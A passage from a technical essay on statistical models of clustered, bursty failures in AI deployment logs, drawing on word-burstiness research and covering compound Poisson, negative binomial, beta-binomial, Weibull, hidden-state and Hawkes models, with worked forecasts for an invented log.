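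The measured adaptation could come from contagion, in which the first mention of a word causes the second, as the term suggests, or from a shared topic. A story about Panama will name Noriega repeatedly whether or not the first mention has any influence. Church also found a result that suggests topics matter. Words that were missing from the first half of a story but present in other stories on similar subjects became more likely in the second half, though less so than words that had already appeared. No earlier mention in the story could have caused this increase, so at least this part of the rise must come from the surrounding material.

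An operator could run the same comparison on a log by checking whether conversations that resemble failing ones, but have not yet failed, later fail more often than average. If they do, differences in risk between conversations explain at least part of the bunching.

### Two words with the same average gap

The studies of news stories count words within separate documents. Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter (2009), in *Beyond word frequency*, instead treated text as a timeline and measured the gaps between successive uses of a word. Their main source was talk.origins, a group on the early discussion network Usenet where people argued about evolution and creationism. Its messages from September 1986 to March 2008 contained about 200 million words. They put the messages in date order but kept each thread together, and studied the 2,128 words that occurred more than 10,000 times.

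"Theory" and "also" each appeared about once every 820 words on average. If each word's uses were independent, the gaps between them would follow an exponential distribution, as the waits between failures do under the Poisson model. For both words, Altmann and colleagues found more very short and very long gaps than expected, and fewer near the average. They described each word by the shape parameter of a Weibull distribution, which is 1 for independent uses and lower for burstier ones. The shape parameter was 0.85 for "also" and 0.46 for "theory".

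The fitted curves show what this difference means in practice:

| | Shape | Gaps under 82 words | Gaps over 4,100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent uses | 1 | 10% | 0.7% |
| "also" | 0.85 | 14% | 1.5% |
| "theory" | 0.46 | 40% | 4.5% |

So "theory" is six or seven times as likely as an independent word to disappear for five times its average gap.

Across all the words studied, the shape ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9. Earlier research had found that function words, such as conjunctions, nearly follow the Poisson pattern, while names and common nouns are burstier. Altmann and colleagues confirmed that the burstiest words are the topical ones, but found that the split between function words and content words doesn't explain the differences in burstiness. Among words with average gaps of 2,000 to 3,000 words, "design", "selection", "intelligent" and the name "Wilkins" had shapes of about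 0.4 or less. The content words "give", "try" and "certainly" had shapes of about 0.8, as high as those of many function words.

A better explanation was how much a word's use depends on the subject under discussion. Altmann and colleagues sorted words into four classes, from names of particular things, such as "Darwin", to highly abstract operators, such as "hence". Words in the more abstract classes were less bursty at every frequency. Class accounted for 32% of the variation in shape, while frequency accounted for 26%. They also compared 116 pairs of equally frequent words, each made up of a common noun and a verb from a more abstract class, such as "believe". The verb was less bursty in 103 of the pairs.

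By analogy, a failure tied to a subject, such as inventing court cases, should bunch more than one that could occur in almost any reply, such as ignoring a requested word limit. The word counts don't test this, but an operator monitoring one failure of each kind could.

"Oxygen" was among the burstiest words, with a shape of about 0.25, because people's interest in discussing it came and went, even though oxygen itself is always present. A weakness in an AI system can likewise be present in every week of the log but cause failures only when users raise a subject that triggers it. A month without failures is therefore evidence about what users were asking, but little evidence that the weakness is gone.

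Altmann and colleagues conclude that anyone who estimates the frequency of "theory" from a short extract will get very different answers depending on where the extract comes from. The invented log has the same problem. An operator who reviewed only week 4 would estimate 110 failing turns per million, while reviewing only week 8 would give an estimate of 10, and reviewing any other single week would give zero. Each sample covers only one short period, even though it contains 100,000 turns.

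The Usenet data also show why contagion and varying risk are hard to separate, even with the gaps between events as well as the counts. Altmann and colleagues modelled the gaps as a kind of memory, in which the chance of using a word falls steadily as the distance from its last use grows. This resembles contagion, but they note that the same process is mathematically a Poisson process whose rate varies at random, which is varying risk, so even a perfect fit to the gaps would not distinguish the two.

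### From single words to topics, and from topics to failures

Tracking a single word is a crude way to track a topic, since a writer can discuss a war for pages without using the word "war". Degli Esposti and Montemurro (2026), in *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation*, extended the method to groups of related words in 28 literary and scientific texts. They represented each word by 300 numbers, chosen so that words with related meanings have similar numbers. For each text, they found the 20 directions in which these numbers varied most. In *War and Peace*, one direction ran from personal talk ("really", "yourself", "feel") to military vocabulary ("regiment", "infantry", "cavalry").

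An event was any word in the top 5% along a direction, so "regiment" and "cavalry" could both count as returns to the same subject. Burstiness was the standard deviation of the gaps between events divided by their mean, which is about 0.975 for independent events at this frequency. The military direction scored 1.88. A direction for physical action, with words such as "walked" and "screaming", had the highest score in the book, 2.02.

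Degli Esposti and Montemurro compared each text with two scrambled versions of it. One put the words in random order, and the other kept the long-range pattern in how common and rare words alternate, without regard to their meanings. The original was burstier than both versions for every direction in every text. In *War and Peace*, the scrambled scores for the action direction were 0.97 and 0.99. The bursts therefore come from the way writers return to related material, and neither the vocabulary nor the general long-range pattern is enough to produce them. Their strength varies a good deal, and no direction in *Great Expectations* scored above 1.25.

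This supports grouping failures by subject even when the prompts share no distinctive words. To conclude that failures in a log are bursty, we would also need to show that subjects bunch in chat traffic as they do in books, and that the failure depends on the subject.

The first step is plausible within a conversation and less certain between conversations. A novel has one author who stays with a battle for several chapters. A deployment log mixes thousands of people with unrelated concerns, who write about the same subject only when something like a news story prompts them to. The Usenet group had many authors but a single theme, and keeping its threads intact preserved bursts that sorting strictly by time would have broken up. An operator who sorts all turns by time may therefore see little bunching in a log, even when failures bunch heavily within individual conversations.

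The contrast that Sharma and colleagues found between relationships and software shows that risk can depend on the topic, but the difference has to be large for failures to bunch noticeably. Suppose a topic's share of traffic rises from 1% one week to 3% the next. If the topic fails twice as often as everything else, the overall failure rate rises by only about 2%, too little to notice. If all the failures come from that topic, the overall rate triples. Bursty topics produce visibly bursty failures only when most of the failures belong to those topics. Until the operator has measured how failures are spread through the log, they can only infer from the bursty topics that failures are bursty too.

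### Failures that concentrate within tasks

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents, provides evidence about AI failures themselves. It tested 15 models on 600 computer tasks in which other agents supplied outdated or contradictory information. To pass a task, a model had to pass several checks, such as whether it had found the right fact in a screenshot or released a shared lock.

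GPT-6 Astra passed 66.7% of individual checks. If failed checks were independent, it would have passed 13.8% of the tasks, but it passed 28.7%. Its failed checks were concentrated in fewer tasks, so more tasks had no failures, just as eight of the ten weeks in the invented log had no failures. All 15 models showed this pattern.

Lai and colleagues summarise it with a measure they call co-failure lift: the chance that a second check fails once one has failed, divided by the chance under independence. A lift of 1 means no bunching. Their results for four of the models are:

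| Model | Lift, all tasks | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.49 | 2.10 | 1.37 | 1.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.47 | 1.42 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.42 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.40 | 2.26 | 1.17 | 1.06 |

Lai and colleagues interpret the high lift on easy tasks as a sign that an early mistake ruins the rest, and the low lift on hard tasks as a gradual build-up of separate errors. Contagion would then occur only on the easy tasks. The lift is weaker evidence for this than their account suggests, because it is calculated without using the order of the mistakes. It could also be high because one misread screenshot causes three checks to fail at once, or because an apparently easy task contains a feature that makes every check harder.

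The results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that its risk of failure varies between tasks. Its lift is 1.42 over all tasks but close to 1 within each group, so most of its bunching comes from mixing tasks of different difficulty. The same mixing probably contributes to the overall figures for the other models.

The paper gives two different accounts of how tasks were grouped. In the main text, the groups are based on the length of a reference solution, and in the appendix, on how other models performed. Sol's figures fit the appendix better, because its scores on short, medium and long tasks were 66.7%, 66.8% and 51.7%, and mixing groups this similar would give an overall lift of only about 1.1. If "hard" means that most models failed, a lift near 1 is partly a result of arithmetic, because the lift can't exceed one divided by the failure rate. When nearly every check fails, that limit is close to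 1, so the lift can't reveal much bunching.

The benchmark also differs greatly from a deployment log. Every task contains a deliberate conflict, and even the best model failed a third of the checks, so these failures are common. The lift describes bunching within a task, but it doesn't measure whether a failure in one task makes a failure in the next more likely.

An operator can still calculate the same measure from a log. In the invented log, a randomly chosen failing turn has nine other turns in its conversation, and on average 35% of those also fail. Dividing by the overall rate of 12 per million gives a lift of about 29,000. This is much higher than the benchmark's lift mainly because the failure is so rare, which makes the highest possible lift about 83,000, compared with about 3 in the benchmark. The 35% is more useful for comparing failure modes of different rarity.

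## Models in which failures arrive in groups

Three count models allow for clustered failures. The compound Poisson model treats clusters as independent events, each containing one or more failures. The negative binomial lets the failure rate vary, and the beta-binomial gives each conversation its own chance of failing. All three leave the expected number of failing turns next week at 1.2 but make a week without failures more likely.

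### Compound Poisson: clusters as independent events

The compound Poisson model keeps the Poisson assumptions but applies them to clusters instead of turns. Clusters arrive independently at a constant rate, and each brings a random number of failures. Let c be the expected number of clusters and S the number of failures in one cluster. The expected number of failures is then c × E[S], where E[S] is the average cluster size. The variance has two parts:

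- Cluster sizes vary. Each cluster contributes Var(S), and there are c clusters on average, so this part is c × Var(S).
- The number of clusters varies. A Poisson count with mean c has variance c, and each cluster brings E[S] failures on average, so this part is c × E[S]².

Var(S) + E[S]² equals E[S²], the average of the squared sizes, so the total variance is c × E[S²]. Dividing by the mean, c × E[S], gives a variance-to-mean ratio of E[S²]/E[S], which is 1 only if every cluster contains a single failure. *A Sliding Blocks Estimator for the Extremal Index* (2008) uses the same variance for clusters of extreme values.

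If conversations are the clusters, the sizes in the invented log are 6, 3, 2 and 1. Their average is 3 and the average of their squares is 12.5, so the variance-to-mean ratio is 12.5/3, or about 4.2. The variance for the whole log is 4 × 12.5 = 50, compared with 12 under the Poisson model. If episodes are the clusters, the sizes are 11 and 1 and the ratio is 61/6, or about 10. This matches the ratio for the weekly counts because each episode fell within one week.

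The chance that a stretch has no failures is exp(−c). Cluster sizes don't affect it, because a stretch is free of failures only if no cluster arrives.

This model has good mathematical support when failures are rare. *Inference for the limiting cluster size distribution of extreme values* (Robert, 2009) describes the theory for a series of measurements that occasionally rises above a very high level. Suppose the series behaves the same way throughout and stretches far apart are almost independent. If the distribution of the number of crossings converges as the level rises, its limit must be a compound Poisson distribution, whatever happens inside each cluster. *Compound Poisson approximation* (Barbour and Chryssaphinou, 2001) lists insurance, reliability theory and molecular sequence analysis among the model's uses.

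*Stein's method and locally dependent point process approximation* (2011) points out that the error of a Poisson approximation does not shrink as the number of rare events grows, so a longer log does not make the simple Poisson model more accurate. The conditions for the compound Poisson model can also fail. An update to the deployed model halfway through the log would change the system's behaviour, and a topic that stayed in the news for months could make failures in distant parts of the log dependent on each other.

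### The forecast for next week

If conversations are independent and 0.4 failing ones are expected next week, the chance of at least one failing turn is 1 − exp(−0.4), or 33%. If only episodes are independent, 0.2 episodes are expected and the chance is 18%. The Poisson model for turns gave a chance of 70%.

The full forecast also needs the cluster sizes. Robert describes a method from insurance, Panjer's algorithm, that builds it up one count at a time. If π(j) is the share of clusters with j failures, the chance of m failures is:

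P(m) = (c/m) × [1 × π(1) × P(m − 1) + 2 × π(2) × P(m − 2) + … + m × π(m) × P(0)]

With conversations as clusters, P(0) is 0.670 and each of the four observed sizes has a share of 1/4. The chance of exactly one failure is therefore 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.670, or 0.067. The chance of two is (0.4/2) × (0.25 × 0.067 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.670), or 0.070. Continuing in this way, and repeating the calculation for episodes, gives these forecasts:

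| Failing turns next week | Independent turns | Independent conversations | Independent episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.1% | 67.0% | 81.9% |
| 1 | 36.1% | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 7.0% | 0.4% |
| 3 or 4 | 11.3% | 8.4% | under 0.1% |
| 5 to 10 | 0.8% | 10.2% | under 0.1% |
| 11 or more | 1 in 16 million | 0.6% | 9.5% |

All three columns have a mean of 1.2 failures a week. The lower chance of any failure should not reassure the operator much, because weeks with failures have more of them on average. The average number in such a week is 1.7 if turns are independent, 3.6 if conversations are, and 6.6 if episodes are.

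The clustered forecasts fit the log far better, but part of that fit is automatic. The episode column gives a week like week 4 a 9.5% chance because its cluster sizes come from the same log, in which one week in ten was like that. It also gives almost no probability to counts from 3 to 10, only because neither observed episode was that size.

The operator must also decide what counts as a cluster. Robert describes two common rules for a series of observations. One divides the series into blocks and counts all events in the same block as one cluster. The other joins events into one cluster if fewer than a set number of ordinary observations lie between them. In the invented log, blocks of one conversation give four clusters and blocks of one week give two.

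Conversations A, B and C were all about the same topic, which is stronger evidence against their independence than their timing. If failures were independent and 0.4 failing conversations were expected per week, the chance of three or more in at least one of ten weeks would be about 8%, which is low but not low enough to settle the question. The shared topic makes 18% the better forecast for this log, although that forecast rests on only two episodes.

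### Negative binomial: a rate that varies

When the negative binomial is used to model clustering, the failure rate varies between users or stretches of log, rather than being fixed but uncertain. The rate follows a gamma distribution, and failures are independent given the rate. *Trial design considerations in the face of overdispersion and time-varying event rates* (2026) uses the model this way for asthma trials, where patients have similar but not identical rates. Church and Gale's mixture model for words also includes the negative binomial as a well-known special case.

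The mean is μ, the average of the possible expected counts. *Maximum-likelihood regression with systematic errors for astronomy and the physical sciences* (2024) gives a general rule for the variance of a distribution whose parameter is random. The variance is the average variance for a known parameter plus the variance of the mean as the parameter changes. For a Poisson count whose expected value follows a gamma distribution with shape r, the first part is μ and the second is the variance of the gamma distribution, μ²/r. The total is μ + μ²/r, so a small r means strong clustering and a very large r makes the model nearly Poisson. The chance of no failures is (r/(r + μ))^r.

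A single log gives only one total, which isn't enough to estimate how much totals vary. For the invented log, we can use the variance of 50 from the compound Poisson model. Setting 12 + 144/r equal to 50 gives r = 3.79.

The same distribution also describes independent clusters, because the negative binomial has both a gamma-Poisson form and a compound Poisson form (*Augment-and-Conquer Negative Binomial Processes*, 2012). In the compound form, the number of clusters is Poisson and their sizes follow a logarithmic distribution, so clusters of one failure are the most common and larger clusters are steadily rarer (*Negative Binomial Process Count and Mixture Modeling*, 2012). With the values fitted here, the expected number of clusters is 5.4, with an average of 2.2 failures each, and 53% of clusters would be single failures. The log had four clusters, only one of which was a single failure,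 but numbers this small are compatible with either description.

A good negative binomial fit therefore does not show whether the failure rate varied or failures came in batches. Confusingly, some statisticians call any distribution with a random parameter "contagious", even when no event causes another, and some call it "compound", which can cause confusion with the compound Poisson model.

### Beta-binomial: a different risk in each conversation

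The beta-binomial model accounts for the limited number of turns in a conversation. Each conversation has its own per-turn failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. Given that probability, the turns fail independently. The average failure probability is q = α/(α + β).

Two turns in the same conversation share a failure probability, so if one fails, the other is more likely to fail too. The intracluster correlation, ρ, is the correlation between their outcomes. It is 0 if every conversation has the same risk, and 1 if each conversation fails either in every turn or in none. In the beta-binomial model it equals 1/(α + β + 1). The number of failures in a conversation of n turns has mean nq, and its variance is the binomial variance, nq(1 − q), multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

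We can estimate ρ in the invented log by counting pairs of turns. Each conversation of ten turns contains 45 pairs, so the log contains 4.5 million. Both turns failed in 15 pairs from conversation A, three from B and one from C, for a total of 19, or 4.2 per million. If turns failed independently, we would expect 0.00014 per million. For a failure this rare, ρ is almost exactly the chance that both turns fail divided by the chance that one does, which is 4.2/12, or 0.35, the same 35% used in the co-failure lift. The variance multiplier is 1 + 9 × 0.35, or about 4.2, which matches the ratio from the compound Poisson model.

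These values imply that α + β is about 1.84 and α is about 0.00002. About 4.7 in 100,000 conversations contain a failure, so the chance of at least one failure among next week's 10,000 conversations is 37%. The compound Poisson model with independent conversations gave 33%. The beta-binomial forecast is higher because it spreads the same expected number of failing turns over slightly more conversations.

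The model also has a contagion version, in which each failure in a conversation raises the chance that the next turn fails and each good turn lowers it. With the values from the invented log, the first turn has a 12 in a million chance of failing. If it fails, the second turn has a 35% chance of failing, and if both fail, the third has a 52% chance. This version gives exactly the same distribution of failure counts as the version in which each conversation has its own fixed risk.

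| Model | Mean | Variance | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound Poisson | c × E[S] | c × E[S²] | exp(−c) |
| Negative binomial | μ | μ + μ²/r | (r/(r + μ))^r |
| Beta-binomial, one conversation of n turns | nq | nq(1 − q)(1 + (n − 1)ρ) | (β + i)/(α + β + i), multiplied together for i = 0 to n − 1 |

The beta-binomial suits a log in which the main link between failures is a shared conversation. Unlike the negative binomial, it can't produce more failures than a conversation has turns. But it models conversations as independent, so it doesn't account for the episode in week 4. An operator could use topics as the clusters instead, but would then need to know how many turns each topic had, including topics without failures.

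Models of text use a closely related model, the Dirichlet compound multinomial, which replaces the two outcomes of a turn with every word in a vocabulary. Each document has its own word probabilities, so a word that has appeared once in a document is more likely to appear there again. *Modeling Word Burstiness Using the Dirichlet Distribution* (Madsen, Kauchak and Elkan, 2005) compared it with a model that uses the same word probabilities for every document in a class. On 18,828 newsgroup messages in 20 classes, the Dirichlet compound multinomial had a perplexity of 2,609, compared with 5,311 for the other model. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts new text.

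That is a large gain for one extra setting, but Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a single setting can't capture the burstiness of each word. In effect, every word has the same intracluster correlation. An operator who fitted this model to 20 failure modes together would be assuming that they all bunch equally strongly. Fitting a separate beta-binomial to each failure mode avoids this, provided that each has enough failures.

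### One fitted model, two forecasts

A model fitted to ten weeks is not enough on its own to forecast one week. The negative binomial fitted to the invented log has a mean of 12, a variance of 50 and a shape of 3.79. Next week will have a tenth of the traffic, so its mean is 1.2, but its shape depends on how long each random rate lasts.

If one random rate holds throughout a ten-week stretch, the shape stays at 3.79 and the chance of a week without failures is (3.79/4.99)^3.79, or 35%. This assumption is common in analyses of medical trials. *Decline of COPD exacerbations in clinical trials over two decades* (2019), which analyses flare-ups of a chronic lung disease, gives each patient one rate throughout observation. If the expected count is μ, the variance is μ(1 + φμ), where φ is 1/r and does not depend on the length of observation.

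Suppose instead that the rate changes at random in every short stretch, independently of earlier ones. The ten-week total is then the sum of ten independent weekly counts, and when independent negative binomial counts of the same kind are added, their shapes add too. *Statistical modelling of conidial discharge of entomophthoralean fungi* (2018), a study of fungi that shoot out spores, uses this rule to get the shape for the sum of four counts, multiplying the shape for one count by four. For the invented log, the shape for one week is 0.379, and the chance of a week without failures is (0.379/1.579)^0.379, or 58%.

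| How long a rate lasts | Shape for one week | Variance-to-mean ratio for one week | Chance of no failure next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten weeks | 3.79 | 1.3 | 35% |
| One small stretch | 0.379 | 4.2 | 58% |

Both rows have the same ten-week total, so no test of fit to such totals could distinguish them, but counts for shorter stretches can help. If one rate had held throughout the log, the weekly counts would have a ratio near 1. Their actual ratio is about 10, which is strong evidence against the 35% forecast.

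The 35% also applies only if next week belongs to a new stretch with its own failure rate. If next week had the same rate as the log, the twelve failures in the log would be evidence about that rate. Updating the gamma distribution with them would lower the chance of a week without failures to 31%, close to the Poisson forecast of 30%.

Failure rates in real traffic seem to change within a few weeks. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more between weeks of one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Updates to the system prompt and other adjustments may have caused some of this variation, but a single rate for a whole log is still a poor default.

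In the compound Poisson model, the number of clusters scales with traffic while their sizes stay the same, so a tenth of the traffic brings a tenth of the clusters. This works if clusters are short compared with the forecast period. If clusters usually lasted three weeks, a one-week forecast would cover only part of each one, and next week's risk would depend on whether a cluster was already under way.

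### The detection threshold when failures come in threes

Clustering also weakens a promise that an audit will find any new failure above a certain rate. The threshold of about 2.9 per 100,000 in hypothesis H3 came from requiring ten occurrences among 700,000 independently sampled items. For illustration, suppose instead that a new type of failure always enters the sample in groups of three, which is not an estimate for ChatGPT.

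Three groups would give only nine occurrences, so the audit needs four. As before, the chance of falling short may be at most 0.5% for each type. The Poisson mean at which three or fewer groups have a 0.5% chance is 10.98. That is 32.9 expected occurrences, and dividing by 700,000 gives a threshold of 4.7 per 100,000. The same calculation for other group sizes gives:

| Failures per group | Groups needed | Expected groups required | Threshold per 100,000 |
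|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20.0 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 5 | 12.6 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 2 | 7.4 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.3 | 7.6 |

Using the original threshold for a failure that comes in threes would result in twenty times the intended risk. At 2.86 per 100,000, the sample would contain about 6.7 groups on average, and the chance of seeing fewer than four is 10%.

The sampling method gives some protection against grouped failures. Williams and colleagues picked turns uniformly at random, and their graders labelled only the last reply in each sampled item. The GPT-5.4 sample covered about 700,000 conversations and had roughly the same number of items, so few conversations can have contributed more than one item. A conversation with six failures would usually add one failure or none to the sample. Groups in the sample would have to come from links between conversations, such as a shared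 prompt template or a topic in the news.

For tests that compare failure rates before and after a software change, *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) similarly treats the waiting time calculated from a Poisson model as a lower bound on the time needed with real data. The bound holds for overdispersed failures, but not for failures that arrive more regularly than Poisson events, as when a part wears out at regular intervals.

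### Why two to four clusters do not reveal the cluster sizes

The invented log has only four failing conversations, or two episodes, which is too few to show how large clusters tend to be. If half of all failing conversations had seven or more failing turns, a sample of four would still include none of them about 6% of the time. If half of all episodes fell within some size range, a sample of two would include none of them 25% of the time.

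The variance is especially sensitive to large groups because it depends on the squares of group sizes. Conversation A, with six failures, contributes 36 of the 50 in the sum of squares. Without it, the variance-to-mean ratio would fall from 4.2 to 2.3. If all ten of its turns had failed, the ratio would rise to 7.1.

Four cluster sizes are also too few to distinguish one family of distributions from another. In a geometric distribution, each failure in a cluster has the same chance of being followed by another. With the observed average of 3, this distribution has a ratio of 5, while a logarithmic distribution with the same average has a ratio of 6.7. The sizes 6, 3, 2 and 1 are only 1.6 times as probable under the geometric distribution as under the logarithmic one, which is not enough to justify preferring it.

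Robert's simulations show that the problem persists with much more data. He generated 500 series of 2,000 observations from each of three processes with known cluster sizes, and estimated the share of clusters of each size using between 50 and 250 extreme values per series, or roughly 25 to 190 clusters. The estimates for clusters of one event had little bias, but those for clusters of four or more could have a large bias, and he concluded that good estimates seemed very difficult to obtain. His task was harder in one respect, because he had to infer the clusters from counts in blocks, while an operator can read the conversations, but the operator of the invented log has only four clusters to work with.

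An operator planning for a bad week should try several cluster-size distributions, including some with clusters larger than any seen so far. *Heavy-Tailed Loss Frequencies from Mixtures of Negative Binomial and Poisson Counts* (2022) offers one way to do this for insurance losses, by letting a second parameter of the negative binomial vary at random, which can make very large counts much more likely. Cluster sizes from similar failure modes or earlier model versions may also help, if there is reason to think those failures cluster in the same way.

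The chance of at least one failure next week is easier to estimate because it depends only on how many clusters arrive, but it is still very uncertain. With four independent conversations, the forecast is 33% and Garwood's exact interval gives a range of 10% to 64%. With two independent episodes, the forecast is 18% and the range is 2% to 51%.

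## Models of the gap until the next failure

The last failure in the invented log came in week 8, in conversation D, and weeks 9 and 10 had none. As used so far, the count models give the same forecast for week 11 whether the last failure happened an hour ago or a month ago. To use the time since the last failure, the operator needs a model of the gaps between failures. It is best to measure each gap in turns across the whole log, because gaps in hours also depend on how busy the service was. At 12 failures per million turns, the average gap is about 83,000 turns, or five-sixths of a week.

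### Hazard and survival

The hazard h(t) is the chance that a gap between failures ends at the next turn, given that it lasts at least t turns. The survival function S(t) is the chance that a gap lasts longer than t turns.

Either function determines the other. To last longer than t turns, a gap must get through each of those turns without a failure, so S(t) is the product of the factors 1 − h for all of them. When the hazards are small, 1 − h is almost exactly exp(−h), and the product becomes:

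S(t) = exp(−sum of the hazards up to t)

If the hazard is a constant λ, the probability that a gap lasts longer than t is S(t) = exp(−λt), so the gaps follow the exponential distribution of the Poisson model. Any other distribution of gaps means that the hazard changes with the time since the last failure. A rising hazard suits parts that wear out. A falling hazard makes failures bunch together, because the next failure is most likely soon after the last one.

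### Weibull gaps

The Weibull distribution is the simplest common model with a falling hazard. It has a shape k and a scale s:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k), with hazard h(t) = (k/s) × (t/s)^(k − 1)

A shape k of 1 gives the exponential distribution, and a shape below 1 gives a falling hazard. The mean gap M equals s × Γ(1 + 1/k), so the mean and the shape determine the scale s.

A shape of 0.5 is easy to calculate with and close to the 0.46 for "theory" in the Usenet data. In that case Γ(3) = 2, so s is half the mean gap and S(t) = exp(−√(2t/M)). The results differ greatly from those for exponential gaps with the same mean:

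| | Exponential | Weibull, shape 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps shorter than a tenth of the mean | 9.5% | 36% |
| Gaps longer than five means | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Median gap, as a share of the mean | 69% | 24% |

If the gaps between failures follow a Weibull distribution with shape 1/2, the hazard halves each time the quiet spell becomes four times as long. It equals the average failure rate when the spell has lasted half the mean gap, and a quarter of that rate at eight mean gaps. After a quiet spell of length t, the expected remaining wait is M × (1 + √(2t/M)), where M is the mean gap, so the wait starts at M and grows as the spell continues.

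A renewal model treats the gaps between failures as independent draws from one distribution, so the chance of a failure depends only on the time since the last one. Real gaps may not be independent. Altmann and colleagues found that successive gaps between uses of a word were positively correlated, so short gaps tended to follow short gaps. The correlation was usually less than 0.2 and faded slowly for gaps further apart. A renewal model can't represent this correlation, even when its gap distribution fits well.

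### Why a random moment tends to fall in a long gap

An operator who starts waiting at an arbitrary moment will usually wait longer for the next failure than one who starts just after a failure. Long gaps cover more of the log than short ones, so an arbitrary moment is more likely to fall inside one. *The Waiting-Time Paradox* (2020) gives the example of a bus timetable with gaps of 4 and 12 minutes.

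Passengers wait 4 minutes 24 seconds on average. This is longer than 3 minutes 20 seconds, half the average gap of 6 minutes 40 seconds, because a passenger is more likely to arrive during a 12-minute gap than a shorter one.

The general formula appears in a discussion by Masuda and Hiraoka (2020), in *Waiting-time paradox in 1922*, of an essay on Tokyo trams by the physicist Torahiko Terada. The chance that a random moment falls in a gap of a given length is proportional to how common such gaps are, multiplied by their length. Within the gap, the moment is equally likely to be anywhere, so the average remaining wait is half the gap. Averaging over all gaps gives:

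mean wait from a random moment = (average squared gap) / (2 × average gap)

The expected wait from a randomly chosen moment until the next failure is M × (1 + C²)/2, where M is the mean gap between failures and C² is the variance of the gaps divided by the square of their mean. If failures come at regular intervals, C² is 0 and the expected wait is half a mean gap. For exponential gaps, C² is 1 and the expected wait is one mean gap. For Weibull gaps with a shape of 0.5, C² is 5 and the expected wait is three mean gaps.

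If the invented log had gaps of this kind, the answer to "when next?" would depend on when the operator asked:

| Model and starting point | Mean wait, turns | Median wait, turns | Chance of a failure within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, any moment | 83,000 | 58,000 | 70% |
| Weibull, just after a failure | 83,000 | 20,000 | 79% |
| Weibull, random moment | 250,000 | 117,000 | 46% |
| Weibull, two weeks after the last failure | 266,000 | 147,000 | 39% |

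At the end of week 10, between two and three weeks had passed since the last failure. With an assumed shape of 0.5, the chance of a failure in week 11 is therefore 34% to 39%. This is close to the forecasts from models that treat conversations as independent, but the agreement is a coincidence because the shape was not fitted to the log.

The Weibull distribution can understate the spread of waits. Inoue, Sazuka and Scalas (2010), in *On-line trading as a renewal process*, studied how long customers of an online bank wait for its exchange rate to change after checking it at a random time. The waits had a standard deviation of 74 minutes in the bank's data, but only 60 minutes in their Weibull model. They suggest that the longest gaps between changes were more common than a Weibull distribution predicts.

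### Quiet spells after a fix

If a fix does nothing, the chance of two weeks without a failure after it is still 9% under the Poisson model. With Weibull gaps of shape 0.5 and the same average rate, it depends on when the fix went out:

| When the fix ships | Chance of two clean weeks if the fix did nothing | Clean weeks needed to bring this down to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Any time, exponential gaps | 9% | 2.5 |
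| Just after a failure | 11% | 3.7 |
| One week after the last failure | 32% | 7.6 |
| At a random moment | 36% | 9.4 |

The third row is probably the most realistic, since it takes time to find a cause and write a fix. By then the hazard has fallen on its own, so the failure-free period that follows is weak evidence that the fix worked. Running the prompts that caused the failure through the repaired system is a more direct check, because it doesn't depend on users sending such prompts again.

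### A hidden state that switches between quiet and active

The Weibull model describes a falling hazard without explaining it. One possible cause is risk that varies over time, which a Cox process represents as a Poisson process with a randomly changing rate. According to *Hawkes Processes* (Laub, Taimre and Pollett, 2015), the statistician Cox introduced the process as part of the early work on such models in the 1950s and 1960s.

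A Markov-modulated Poisson process is a Cox process that switches between a few states, each with a fixed failure rate. The chance of a switch depends only on the current state, and the operator sees the failures but not the state. *Burstiness of Intrusion Detection Process* (2017) uses two states, normal and excited, to model the gaps between events in security data. An AI log might be in the excited state during a week when a troublesome topic is in the news.

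For illustration, suppose that active periods last one week on average and quiet periods nine weeks, and that failures occur at 12 a week in the active state and never in the quiet one. The long-run average is then 1.2 a week, as in the invented log. After a failure, the system must be in the active state. As time passes without another, the operator can update the chance that it still is:

| Time since the last failure | Chance the state is still active | Hazard, failures per week |
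|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12 |
| 1 day | 71% | 8.5 |
| 2 days | 25% | 3.0 |
| 3 days | 6% | 0.7 |
| 7 days | 0.9% | 0.1 |

*Fast MCMC sampling for Markov jump processes and extensions* (2012) notes that the absence of events also gives information about the hidden state. Here, a quiet week is strong evidence that the active period is over, but not that the weakness is gone. Even if nothing has been fixed, a system that has been quiet for a week has about an 81% chance of two more weeks without a failure.

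The hazard also stops falling, unlike the Weibull hazard, and settles at about 0.1 per week, roughly the rate at which new active periods begin. An operator who knows what makes the state active, such as a topic's share of traffic, can predict failures better than either model by monitoring that cause directly.

Finding the states from failures alone takes a lot of data. *The Random Walk Metropolis* (2010) simulates two such processes for 100 seconds each, with the state switching about once a second. One has rates of 10 and 30 events a second, and the other has rates of 10 and 17. The states are easier to distinguish in the first process because its rates differ more. Even the harder case has about 1,350 events on average, while the invented log has twelve failures.

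### Failures that trigger further failures

In a Hawkes process, each failure itself raises the rate for a while. This is the contagion mechanism in continuous time. The rate at time t is:

rate(t) = μ + sum of φ(t − tᵢ) over all earlier failures

Here μ is a constant background rate, tᵢ is the time of an earlier failure, and φ describes how much that failure still adds to the rate. φ is often a jump that decays exponentially.

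The total area under φ is the branching ratio n, the average number of further failures that one failure triggers directly. If n is below 1, the main results follow from adding up the generations:

- A background failure triggers n failures on average, those trigger n² more, and so on. The average cluster size is 1 + n + n² + …, or 1/(1 − n).
- Clusters start at rate μ, so the long-run failure rate is μ/(1 − n).
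- If the number of failures that each one triggers is Poisson, cluster sizes have a variance of n/(1 − n)³. Adding the squared mean gives an average squared size of 1/(1 − n)³. Dividing by the mean size, as in the compound Poisson model, gives a variance-to-mean ratio of 1/(1 − n)² for counts over long windows.

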